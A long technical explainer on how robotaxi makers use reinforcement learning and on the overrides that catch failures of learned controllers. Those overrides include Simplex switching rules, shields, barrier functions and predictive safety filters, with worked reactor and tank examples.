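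The score has three parts. A large language model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A set of rules gives 1 if the explanation matches the plan and 0 if it doesn't. The last part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the expert's path, so even the reinforcement-learning stage partly rewards imitation. The program also scores a plan without having the car drive on to see what happens next. This is narrower than Waymo's inner loop, though both are called reinforcement learning.

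Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the explanations by 45% and their consistency with the plans by 37%. The training rewarded these qualities, so the gains show that it worked as intended but not whether the car became safer. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that planned trajectories without explanations. Those figures combine the effect of the explanations with any effect of reinforcement learning. They also come from only 75 scenes of 20 seconds, in which the other traffic followed its recorded paths and did not react to the car.

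Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, gives reinforcement learning a much larger role. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, the company argues that imitation is not enough when the aim is to drive well rather than to drive like a person. It says it has been building its reinforcement-learning system since 2020 and uses it in production. The system learns its reward from data and simulates how other drivers respond to an automated car, which may differ from how they respond to a human driver. Pony.ai acknowledges that an inaccurate simulation can make the policy worse than one trained by imitation alone.

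The company has since added a second training method. According to *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026), its simulated world is now differentiable, so a program can calculate how a slight change in an action would alter the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning must learn this by trying many actions. Pony.ai claims a tenfold gain in training efficiency for the more structured situations and keeps trial and error for those that are hard to model.

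Pony.ai operates vehicles without anyone at the wheel. The company announced in *Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB*, carried by AAP, that it obtained a permit in 2025 for fully driverless commercial service across Shenzhen and that its fleet had passed 1,159 robotaxis. But it has published no experiment that separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of its sensors, data or other software.

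Tesla discloses its use of reinforcement learning mostly in release notes. In the notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Electrek reproduced in April 2026, Tesla credits an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage with improvements in many driving situations. TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* adds that Tesla trained on harder examples involving small animals and changed the rewards to favour "proactive safety". For complex traffic lights, Tesla used difficult examples from its customers' cars. The notes don't include the algorithm, reward formula or test results.

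That product requires a driver who watches the road. Tesla also runs robotaxis without a safety monitor in the car. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could still say only that this appeared to be happening. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that two weeks later Tesla announced more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. The release notes cover customers' cars, so they do not establish how Tesla trained the version in its robotaxis.

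Wayve, a British company, began with reinforcement learning. Its founder, Alex Kendall, recalls in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that the first demonstration system learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections. The company's engineers now talk more about pre-training, the broad learning before a model specialises. Alex Persin, who leads that work, compared it in an interview with Microsoft to the 16 or 17 years of spatial experience people have before their first driving lesson. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning remains in the current model. According to IoT Insider, Wayve began carrying passengers in London through Uber in September 2026, with a licensed driver in the car to supervise.

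### Which part made the mistake?

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent its remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

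Several things went wrong here, and none clearly involves reinforcement learning. The perception software had apparently found enough reason to stop but not enough to settle the question alone. The agent gave a wrong answer, and the car acted on it although the arms were still visible. Training by reward may have influenced when the car asks for help or how readily it moves off again, but the account contains no evidence either way. In March 2026 the board had not determined a probable cause.

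Other public records are no more specific. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation of similar incidents in October 2025. Its file identifies the product as Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system and the problem as traffic violations around school buses. A regulator can demand a remedy, such as the software recall that Waymo filed that December, without knowing which network was at fault, but the file doesn't help readers judge whether a particular training method is dangerous.

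Crash reports have the same limitation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes promptly, even if they have not verified the information. Companies may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. An outsider would need the version to work out how the company had trained the software, and the narrative to guess which part of the software failed.

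An incident in a car trained partly by reinforcement learning is not evidence that reinforcement learning caused it. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes likewise does not show that reinforcement learning is safe, because the sensors, maps, validation layer and remote staff also contribute to that rate.

Developers can more easily find the cause. Pony.ai trains its driving model to produce a structured statement of intent with each action, such as slowing down because a pedestrian seems about to cross. Its engineers can then ask whether the car failed to see the pedestrian, misjudged the risk, or judged correctly but carried out the action badly. These statements also need checking, because Nvidia found that a model trained only by imitation could give an explanation that contradicted its own plan. Nvidia therefore added a reward for consistency.

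A more direct test is to run the recorded scene through the versions of the software from before and after the reinforcement-learning stage. If both make the same mistake, reinforcement learning did not introduce it, though it didn't remove it either. If only the later version makes the mistake, the reinforcement-learning stage is the most likely cause, provided that nothing else changed between the two. Outsiders can't run this test because only the developer has both versions and the full sensor recording.

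## What failures are the overrides meant to prevent?

An override can work without identifying which part of a system made a mistake, but its designer has to know which mistakes to expect. For example, a cap on valve movement doesn't protect against a frozen level sensor. A spare sensor can, but it won't stop a policy that has learned to run a reactor too hot.

Some failures come from how developers train a policy. The policy may receive inputs unlike its training data, its simulator may differ from reality, or its reward may omit a harm or give it too little weight. Other failures can affect any controller, including a plain PID loop: faulty sensors, stuck valves or brakes, lost communication and slow changes in the equipment. The two categories overlap somewhat, because model predictive control also relies on a model and a scoring formula, either of which can be wrong. But an engineer can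 inspect that model and formula, while a trained policy's errors are in network parameters that are much harder to interpret.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A neural network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Training repeatedly corrects the outputs for inputs similar to those that are common in the data. For other inputs, the output depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate, and nothing in the output itself shows that a valve setting is bad.

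Learning from recorded data can make this worse. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained controllers for a simulated polymerisation reactor on past operating data alone. In this kind of training, a program commonly estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next state)

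Suppose that operators only ever set a coolant valve between 40% and 60% open, and that the true value of every setting is about 10. The data keep the estimates for 40% to 60% close to 10. The estimates for other settings are guesses, so one might be 7 and another 14. The formula selects the 14 and passes this inflated value back to earlier states. A program that could experiment would try the setting and discover the error, but one that learns only from records cannot.

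*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one partial remedy, which is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Durkin and colleagues used another method that evaluates only actions present in the records, but their controllers still had trouble settling exactly on the target.

At a plant, the unfamiliar input might be a start-up, if the records cover only steady production. On the road, it might be a flooded lane that reflects the sky. The simplest sign is a reading outside the range of the training data, but a combination of normal readings can also be new, such as a low temperature with a high pressure. Developers can also train several networks separately and compare their outputs, which tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data. However, the networks can also all produce the same wrong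 answer.

### A simulator that differs from reality

A policy can also fail in a familiar situation because its actions have different effects from those in the simulator. According to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, a 2024 paper, the quality of a trained controller depends heavily on the simulator's fidelity. Durkin and colleagues add that detailed simulators are slow and expensive to build and maintain, so most processes don't have one.

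Training tends to magnify a simulator's errors because it searches for the highest score, and some of the highest scores occur where those errors inflate the result. If a simulated reactor loses heat slightly too easily, the policy learns to run the real one slightly too hot. The Darmstadt heating policy showed a mild mismatch between simulation and reality when it performed better than the factory's rule-based controller in simulation but worse on the real network.

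Other drivers are the hardest thing to simulate for a self-driving car. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies trained among copies of themselves, the method used in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. The tests simulated 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal, and otherwise scored up to 100 for comfort and lane position. The policies averaged 59 among similar policies, 47 among cars controlled by a model of human driving, and 37 among replayed human traffic.

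The fall to 37 exaggerates the problem, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the test car does. A rule-based planner, which had no training partners to adapt to, also fell, from 29 to 21. The modelled drivers react to the test car, so they give a fairer comparison. Among them, the learned policies lost 12 points and the rule-based planner gained one, which suggests that the policies had adapted too closely to their training partners. The learned policies still outscored the rule-based planner in every kind of traffic.

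A simulator is probably wrong if its prediction errors are consistently in the same direction, such as when the reactor is warmer than predicted hour after hour or other cars keep braking later than predicted. Sensor noise instead makes the measured temperature sometimes higher than predicted and sometimes lower.

### A reward that underprices harm

Suppose a policy can run a reactor at its normal temperature or hotter. Running hotter earns 1 extra unit of reward an hour but adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each hour of a safety violation, for which the designer has set a penalty of 1,000 units. The expected penalty is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1 units an hour, so running hotter gains a net 0.9 units an hour. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore runs hotter all the time. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, this causes about 0.9 extra violations on average, yet after penalties it still earns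 about 7,900 units more than running at the normal temperature.

Running hot stops paying only when

penalty > extra reward per hour ÷ extra chance of a violation per hour

In this case the penalty has to exceed 10,000, which is the gain divided by the probability. The designer's penalty of 1,000 was too small, although it looks severe next to a gain of 1.

The designer seldom knows that probability. If the simulator sets it at 1 in 50,000, a penalty of 20,000 lowers the policy's expected reward by only 0.4 units an hour in training, and the policy learns to run hot. At the true probability, the same penalty would have lowered the expected reward by 2 units an hour, enough to keep the policy from doing so. Rare events may also be missing from training. Even at the true probability, a training run of 10,000 simulated hours at the hotter setting has a 37% chance of containing no violation,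 in which case a penalty of any size has no effect.

Delay weakens the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per one-minute step, the penalty for a violation five hours after the decision that caused it shrinks to about 5% of its nominal value. A penalty of 20,000 therefore counts as about 980 at the time of the decision.

A reward can also leave out a harm. A designer worried about overheating might penalise only high temperatures, but AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* (2018) warns that a reactor can be dangerously cold. Unreacted material builds up in the vessel and can all react at once when the temperature rises again.

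A badly designed reward is hard to notice from the control room because the instruments and valves work and the policy scores well. One sign is a temperature that stays just below its limit for weeks. Another is that the number of alarms rises along with the reward, which is why developers need a measure of safety that isn't part of the reward.

### Badly designed rewards for driving

Similar arithmetic shows that many published driving rewards penalize crashes too lightly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

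They then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, that point satisfies

score for parking = *p* × (score for success) + (1 − *p*) × (score for a crash)

A self-driving car's reward might give 100 points for a 10 km trip, 50 for half of it and none for staying parked, with a collision penalty of 100. A crash halfway then scores −50, so driving and parking score the same on average when the car completes one third of its trips, which works out to one crash every 10 km. Any policy that crashes less often scores better by driving than by staying parked. The designer would have to raise the penalty to a million to require 100,000 km between crashes. With a penalty below 50, even a car that was certain to crash halfway would score better than a parked one.

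Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving over not driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American of 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The results concern reward functions in research papers and can't be applied to robotaxi companies, which mostly keep theirs private.

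Researchers kept the penalties low because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty can teach it not to drive at all. *DriveMind* (2025) describes policies that settle at a speed near zero when their reward only penalises collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

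Rewards in 13 of the 19 papers were also based on behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than on results. But a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

In a more recent simulated comparison, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.817 for a policy whose reward, in its analysis, put efficiency ahead of safety. The paper's own method had a rate of 0.190, which is still far from safe. The reward may not fully explain the higher rate, because *DriveMind* describes what appears to be the same reward as making a policy too cautious when used with a different learning algorithm. Developers therefore have to test the trained policy as well as review the reward's design.

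Developers can also check a network's attention (its internal weighting of its inputs) for early signs that a reward isn't working as intended. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares policies with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, on 50 recorded driving scenes. The share of attention that went to the planned route was twice as high under one reward as under another. If a developer adds a penalty for endangering pedestrians and the trained network still gives pedestrians little attention, the penalty may not be working. This is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an action.

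More recent papers than those Knox and colleagues reviewed report the same problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of adding all objectives into one number, which loses their order of priority. Enough reward for comfort and progress can then outweigh the penalty for a collision.

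### Why a penalty is not a hard limit

A hard limit applies at every step, however much the policy would gain by breaking it, whereas a penalty works only during training, by changing the policy's parameters. Once engineers freeze and install the policy, it doesn't check proposed actions against the limit. AIhub's *designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) adds that designers can't easily foresee when, in the lead-up to an accident, the crucial action will occur. The violation that triggers the penalty may come long after the last chance to prevent it.

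Overrides are meant to prevent failures such as runaway reactions. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, explains that the heat from a reaction can grow exponentially with temperature, while a reactor's cooling capacity grows only linearly. Past some point the cooling can't keep up, and the temperature climbs no matter how the controller sets the valves.

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, tested a penalty on a simulated reactor based on a real accident. Near 480 K, a side reaction becomes significant, and it releases seven times as much heat per mole as the main reaction. Based on the constants in their paper, the side reaction speeds up about 65-fold between 475 and 485 K, while heat removal rises by about 10%.

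Whenever the temperature passed 480 K, the training program stopped the run and penalized the policy 100,000 units, compared with a few hundred for a typical safe run. Two policies learned by a standard actor-critic method from different random starting points. Over 50 training runs, the first broke the limit once and the second nine times. The second policy had also broken the limit in three of ten tests before training, but it passed all ten afterwards. The penalty probably helped, but a policy can learn from it only after breaking the limit.

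Another policy in the experiment started as an exact copy of a conventional predictive controller and skipped random exploration. It never broke the limit, and its average cost in the final tests was 92, compared with 604 and 664 for the others. But its cost was already 94 before any training, so nearly all of its performance came from the conventional controller. Each policy was trained only once, so the counts of one, nine and zero illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

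A training program could also warn the agent earlier, with a penalty tied to a runaway criterion, a formula chemical engineers use to tell when a reaction is about to escape control. The penalty could come while the reactor is still recoverable, closer to the action that caused the trouble. The divergence criterion, for example, tests whether small differences in the reactor's state are growing instead of dying away. Kummer, Varga and Abonyi (2019), in *Genetic programming-based development of thermal runaway criteria*, developed new criteria with a program that evolves formulas. *Reactor runaway aware RL Agents for safe reactor operation* (Fricz, Kummer and colleagues, 2026) brings such criteria into reinforcement learning.

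The designer still has to choose how large the penalty should be. In the presentation *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, Kummer asks, "How much do I penalise my agent for behaving unsafely?" He lists a trial on a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

### What constrained reinforcement learning changes

Constrained reinforcement learning takes the safety limit out of the reward and treats it as a separate requirement. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe an early version. The designer marks dangerous conditions as error states, and a policy's risk is the probability that it enters one. The program then looks for a good policy whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. A common form of the problem is:

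maximise expected reward, subject to expected violations ≤ limit

Many training programs solve this by penalizing violations and adjusting the penalty's weight during training. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. It usually changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each value.

For the hot reactor, a designer might allow 0.01 expected violations a year, or one in a century. If the penalty per violation starts at 1,000, the policy runs the reactor hot and exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises until it passes 10,000 and running hot no longer increases the total reward. This is an improvement because the designer doesn't have to work out the 10,000, and engineers can discuss a limit of one violation a century much more sensibly than a penalty in arbitrary units.

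However, this constraint still limits only the average number of violations, so the best policy runs the reactor hot for part of the year. It can run hot for 100 hours every year and still meet the requirement, because that adds only 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 expected violations. The reactor could run away in any of those hours. If the true hourly risk is ten times the simulator's, the same schedule causes an average of one violation a decade.

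*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (2025) imposes a stricter condition from control theory, that an energy-like quantity must never increase as the system moves toward its target, much as a ball loses height while it settles in a bowl. The method builds that quantity from the program's learned estimates of future reward, so the assurance depends on how accurate those estimates are. To enforce a limit at every step, engineers need a safety filter or an interlock.

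### Failures that any controller can suffer

Ordinary equipment faults affect both learned and conventional controllers, but engineers can usually calculate beforehand how a conventional controller will fail. A broken sensor may give a learned controller a pattern of readings that never occurred in training.

**Faulty or frozen sensors.** Suppose the level sensor on the tank from the earlier example freezes at 9 cm while the target is 10 cm. The PID controller keeps accumulating a 1 cm error that it can never remove. With the settings used earlier, the valve opens by another 0.05% every second, going from 48% to fully open in about 17 minutes regardless of the actual water level. A learned policy's response is harder to predict. The three-tank policy that Takami and colleagues trained used a series of readings to detect which way the water was moving, and a frozen sensor would have made moving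 water look still.

Some systems also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as a concentration inside a reactor. Devarakonda and colleagues describe filters and neural networks that infer these quantities from the available readings. One bad sensor can therefore corrupt several estimates. In a car, a camera that repeats its last image may show a clear road after a pedestrian has stepped out. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres for every second the image is frozen.

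A frozen signal is often detectable because it is too steady. Working sensors show small random variations, so a perfectly flat line is suspicious, especially while a valve is moving. So is a camera image that doesn't change while the wheels turn. Drift and small errors are harder to detect, and engineers usually need a second, different sensor for comparison.

The overrides guard against **stuck actuators**. An actuator is the device that carries out a command, such as a valve motor or a car's brakes. If a valve jams, even a correct command from the controller can have no effect. The fault shows up as a gap between the commanded and measured positions, or as a flow that doesn't respond to the command. In a car, the steering angle might stop following the planned curve. A policy trained only with working equipment may keep repeating a command that does nothing.

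Stopping isn't always enough once an actuator has failed. *Optimal control of batch processes via a deterministic Q-learning method* (2019) considers a simulated reactor in which one ingredient flows gradually into another. If the cooling fails, the material already in the vessel keeps reacting and heating up. The controller therefore has to limit both the present temperature and the temperature the reactor would reach if cooling failed. This restricts how much unreacted material can build up in the vessel.

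A learned controller might even help with such a fault. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues study a submarine reactor, where the loss of a coolant pump can force a shutdown. The shutdown protects the reactor but can make the submarine less safe. They investigate using reinforcement learning to control the reactor on natural circulation, in which temperature differences move the coolant without a pump.

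**Lost communication.** A plant's policy may run on a separate computer that sends commands to the distributed control system (DCS). If the link fails, the DCS may hold the last valve position while the process keeps changing, and the operators' screens can look normal for a while. Engineers can detect this by having the policy's computer send a counter that goes up with every message. If the counter stops changing for several cycles, the DCS treats the link as failed.

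A driverless car that loses its mobile connection to remote assistance can still steer and brake, but it can't get help with a confusing scene. A failure on the internal network between the planning computer and the brakes is dangerous within a fraction of a second. Both failures show up as missing replies and messages with old timestamps.

**Slow drift.** Equipment can change so gradually that no single reading looks wrong. For instance, as deposits build up on a heat exchanger, it needs more steam each month to deliver the same heat. A PID controller compensates through its accumulated error, which hides the problem until the steam valve is fully open. A fixed policy may not compensate unless, like the Cusco policy, it receives the accumulated error as an input. Without that input, the process can settle slightly off target and move further away as the deposits thicken.

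If a car's camera bracket shifts by half a degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 44 cm to one side of its true position, enough to affect whether a cyclist seems to be in the car's lane. Engineers look for drift in long records, which may show that a valve opens a little further each week for the same result, or that the camera and lidar readings keep differing in the same direction.

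## When must an override act, and can it be guaranteed to work?

An override must act while its fallback can still keep the system within its limits, which is often well before the system reaches one. With the right switching rule, engineers can prove that the override will do this. But the proof depends on assumptions about sensors, disturbances and equipment that real hardware does not always satisfy.

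### The rule for switching

The best-known switching rule comes from the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to upgrade software in running factories and other control systems. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department whose improved process never reached the plant because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production and the line manager did not want to try again. Simplex lets new software run while older, trusted software is ready to take over. The same arrangement suits a learned controller, which may perform well even though nobody can check its behaviour in every situation.

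A program called the decision module chooses between the two. It uses the recoverable set, which consists of the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its safety limits. At each check it applies this rule:

use the learned action if the next state is certain to be recoverable; otherwise use the fallback

The module only has to check whether the fallback could handle the result of an action, not whether the action is good. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

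Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that a weaker rule, which checks only that the next state is within the limits, can trigger the override too late because physical systems have inertia.

### Why a 95% limit can mean switching at 87%

Suppose a tank must never be more than 95% full. Its level can rise by at most 2 percentage points a minute, the decision module checks it once a minute, and the fallback takes three minutes to stop the rise.

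After the fallback starts, the level can still climb by 3 × 2 = 6 points. The fallback must therefore start at 89% or below. Since the level can also rise by 2 points between checks, the module has to switch at 87%:

switching level = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time for the fallback to take hold)

= 95 − 2 × (1 + 3) = 87

A threshold of 90% starts the fallback too late. If the level is just under 90% at one check, the learned controller stays in charge, and the level is almost 92% at the next. The fallback then starts, but the level can reach nearly 98% before it stops rising. Even if the level is exactly 90% at a check, it could still rise to 96%.

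*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general version of this calculation, which shrinks the recoverable set by the fastest rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

The 87% threshold assumes that the learned controller will take the worst possible action in the next minute. A module that examines each proposed action can be less strict. At 88%, for example, it could accept an action that would raise the level by no more than half a point before the next check, because the fallback can still recover from 88.5%. The module needs a model of how each action affects the level, whereas setting the fixed threshold requires knowing only the fastest possible rise.

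### The proof and its assumptions

Suppose the tank starts in a recoverable state. The module accepts the learned action only if the next state will also be recoverable. If it rejects the action, the fallback takes over, and by definition the fallback keeps a recoverable system recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the tank stays in a recoverable state. Every recoverable state is within the limit, so the level never passes 95%.

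The "state" in this argument includes how far the fallback has progressed. A level of 91% is recoverable if the fallback started a minute ago and needs only two more minutes, but not if it hasn't started.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it would hold even for a controller that chose valve positions at random. It also doesn't show that the system is useful because, as Mehmood and colleagues note, a decision module that rejected every proposal would meet the same safety condition.

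Each assumption can fail, even in the tank:

- **The module knows the true state.** If the sensor reads 1 point low, the module switches at a true level of 88%, and the tank can reach 96%. Lowering the threshold to 86% allows for that error, but no margin is enough for a frozen sensor.
- **Disturbances stay within a known bound.** If someone opens a second inlet and the level rises by 3 points a minute, switching at 87% can end at 99%.
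- **The model is sound.** A tank that narrows towards the top fills faster there, so a rate measured lower down would be too small.
- **The fallback works.** A jammed valve defeats every threshold.
- **The checks finish on time.** If the computer stalls for one extra minute, the level can rise by another 2 points, to 97%.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the fallback and the decision module must run correctly. Sha therefore requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt them.

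Mehmood and colleagues relaxed the requirement for a verified fallback. At every step, their backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned action. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it can show that following it would be safe indefinitely. If the check fails or takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, while the same networks under this scheme kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart. The scheme still needs an accurate model, because the module uses one to check each sequence.

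### A test on a real robot

An experiment by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), reported in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, shows how an inaccurate model can affect the guarantee. They built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The decision module ran every 0.05 seconds and could switch to either of two simple path-following controllers. To trigger a switch, the team reversed the main controller's steering.

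In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, checking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path across 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same check let it stray as far as 11.4 metres. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration.

The team then made the module predict further ahead. Predicting ten steps (half a second) ahead kept the robot within the limit in a more detailed simulator. On the hardware, ten steps worked with either fallback alone, but the robot broke the limit three times when the module could switch between the two. Fifteen steps kept it within 0.68 metres in every test. This is good evidence that the module works for that robot on those paths, but the team chose the extra steps by trial and error, so the proof no longer supports the result.

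Jäger and colleagues then had a neural network drive the robot on an urban test track, with the module looking 12 steps ahead. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for about a second at most. The network had learned by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning, but the switching logic would be the same for either. The checks were fast enough, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, because the team had done the heavy calculation beforehand, which took about 100 minutes per fallback.

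### Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters

A safety filter usually intervenes more gently than Simplex, often by substituting the nearest safe action. Three common types of filter define "safe" differently.

A *shield* is a function of state and action, written S(s, a) in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), that equals 1 if action *a* is safe in state *s* and 0 if it isn't. The policy may choose only among actions marked 1, and a default takes over if there are none. To build a shield, engineers need a model that gives the risk of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes these risks before training and blocks every action above a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. Looking up an action is then fast, but the table of risks can become enormous. Six connected tanks with 100 possible levels each have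 a trillion combinations of levels. A threshold above zero also allows some risk, and in the paper's simulated grid world, agents with these shields still had a few violations during training.

A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. For a tank whose valve responds at once, h could be 95 minus the level. If α is 0.5 per minute, the level may rise up to 2 points a minute at 91% but only half a point at 94%. With the three-minute fallback from the earlier example, this function would be invalid, because at 94% nothing could stop the rise in time. The designer must know how the system responds to each action and find a function that allows for the equipment's limits. Jäger and colleagues call finding such a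 function an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited inputs.

Once such a function exists, the filter can run quickly. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned filter of this type on a real car with a human driver on an oval track. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per step, slowed the car before a turn, and changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to keep the car on the track.

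A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action if it can find a sequence of later actions that would keep the system within its limits, despite any disturbance up to a stated size, and bring it to a region where a known controller can hold it. The filter needs a model, a bound on disturbances and that controller, but not a description of the whole recoverable set. Its main drawback is that it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. In a drone simulation in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a training step took about 12 to 15 milliseconds with the filter and 2.3 without it.

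Their flights with a real drone also show how a guarantee can weaken in practice. The largest measured error in the drone's model was 0.127, but the team set the disturbance bound at 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations, because there were many outliers. They also let the filter relax the limits, at a penalty, when no plan could satisfy them. These choices helped the drone fly, but the formal guarantee no longer covered the largest errors they had measured.

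*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of the standard method for calculating the recoverable set exactly at about six continuous state variables. For larger systems, the researchers train a neural network to estimate the set, and such estimates contain errors. In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that relied on the estimate allowed some violations, while one that simulated the fallback from each proposed action until the car stopped allowed none. The second filter could rely on this check because stopping was always safe in those tasks, which isn't true of a hot reactor or a car on a motorway.

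When no safe action is left, an override can still pick the one with the least predicted harm. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to do this for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. After a hard push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from a nearby person. In a simulated walking task, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. The team ran the policies on a real robot only as a demonstration, and they describe their learned safety estimate as practical rather than a formal certificate.

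### Correcting a policy trained on plant records

Durkin and colleagues, whose simulated polymerisation reactor appeared earlier, also tried a correction that needs neither a model of the reactor nor a recoverable set. They trained a network on past data to predict the cost of an action in a given state. The network's structure makes the predicted cost *convex* in the action, so that a graph of cost against action has the shape of a bowl with no false low points. At each step, the program nudges the policy's action downhill:

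corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the predicted cost

The convex network predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary one, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47. But its slopes were steadier, and following them reduced the actual cost more reliably. Following the two networks' slopes would often have moved the coolant temperature in opposite directions.

Durkin and colleagues scored the policies on a scale where 0 matched a conventional controller's worst run in the data and 100 matched its best. Averaged over three tasks, the correction raised a policy trained by imitation from 39.5 to 71.3. It raised a stronger policy, trained by offline reinforcement learning, only from 92.0 to 92.3. During start-up, the stronger policy's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1. For safety, the improvement in the worst run probably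 matters more than the small drop in the average.

However, better control does not guarantee safety. The cost function adds the errors in temperature and polymer concentration, so being 10 degrees too hot counts the same as being 10 kilograms per cubic metre short of polymer. The reactor runs away at about 365 K, roughly 10 degrees above one of the targets, but the cost function has no extra penalty for reaching that temperature. The correction could make a policy less likely to need an override, but it can't replace one. The tests were also done entirely in simulation.

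### Triggers for unfamiliar inputs

The overrides described so far respond to the system's current or predicted state. Others respond when the policy receives inputs unlike its training data. One way to detect such inputs is to compare the outputs of several separately trained networks, but it is hard to decide how much the outputs must differ before the override should act.

*A Reliability Quantification Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024) tested an alternative, random network distillation. One network has fixed random parameters, and another learns to reproduce its outputs in the states that occur during training. A large gap between their outputs should indicate an unfamiliar state. In a simulation of a point moving towards a goal, the gap was small in some places even before training, when every state was unfamiliar, so a small gap could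 occur by chance in an unfamiliar state.

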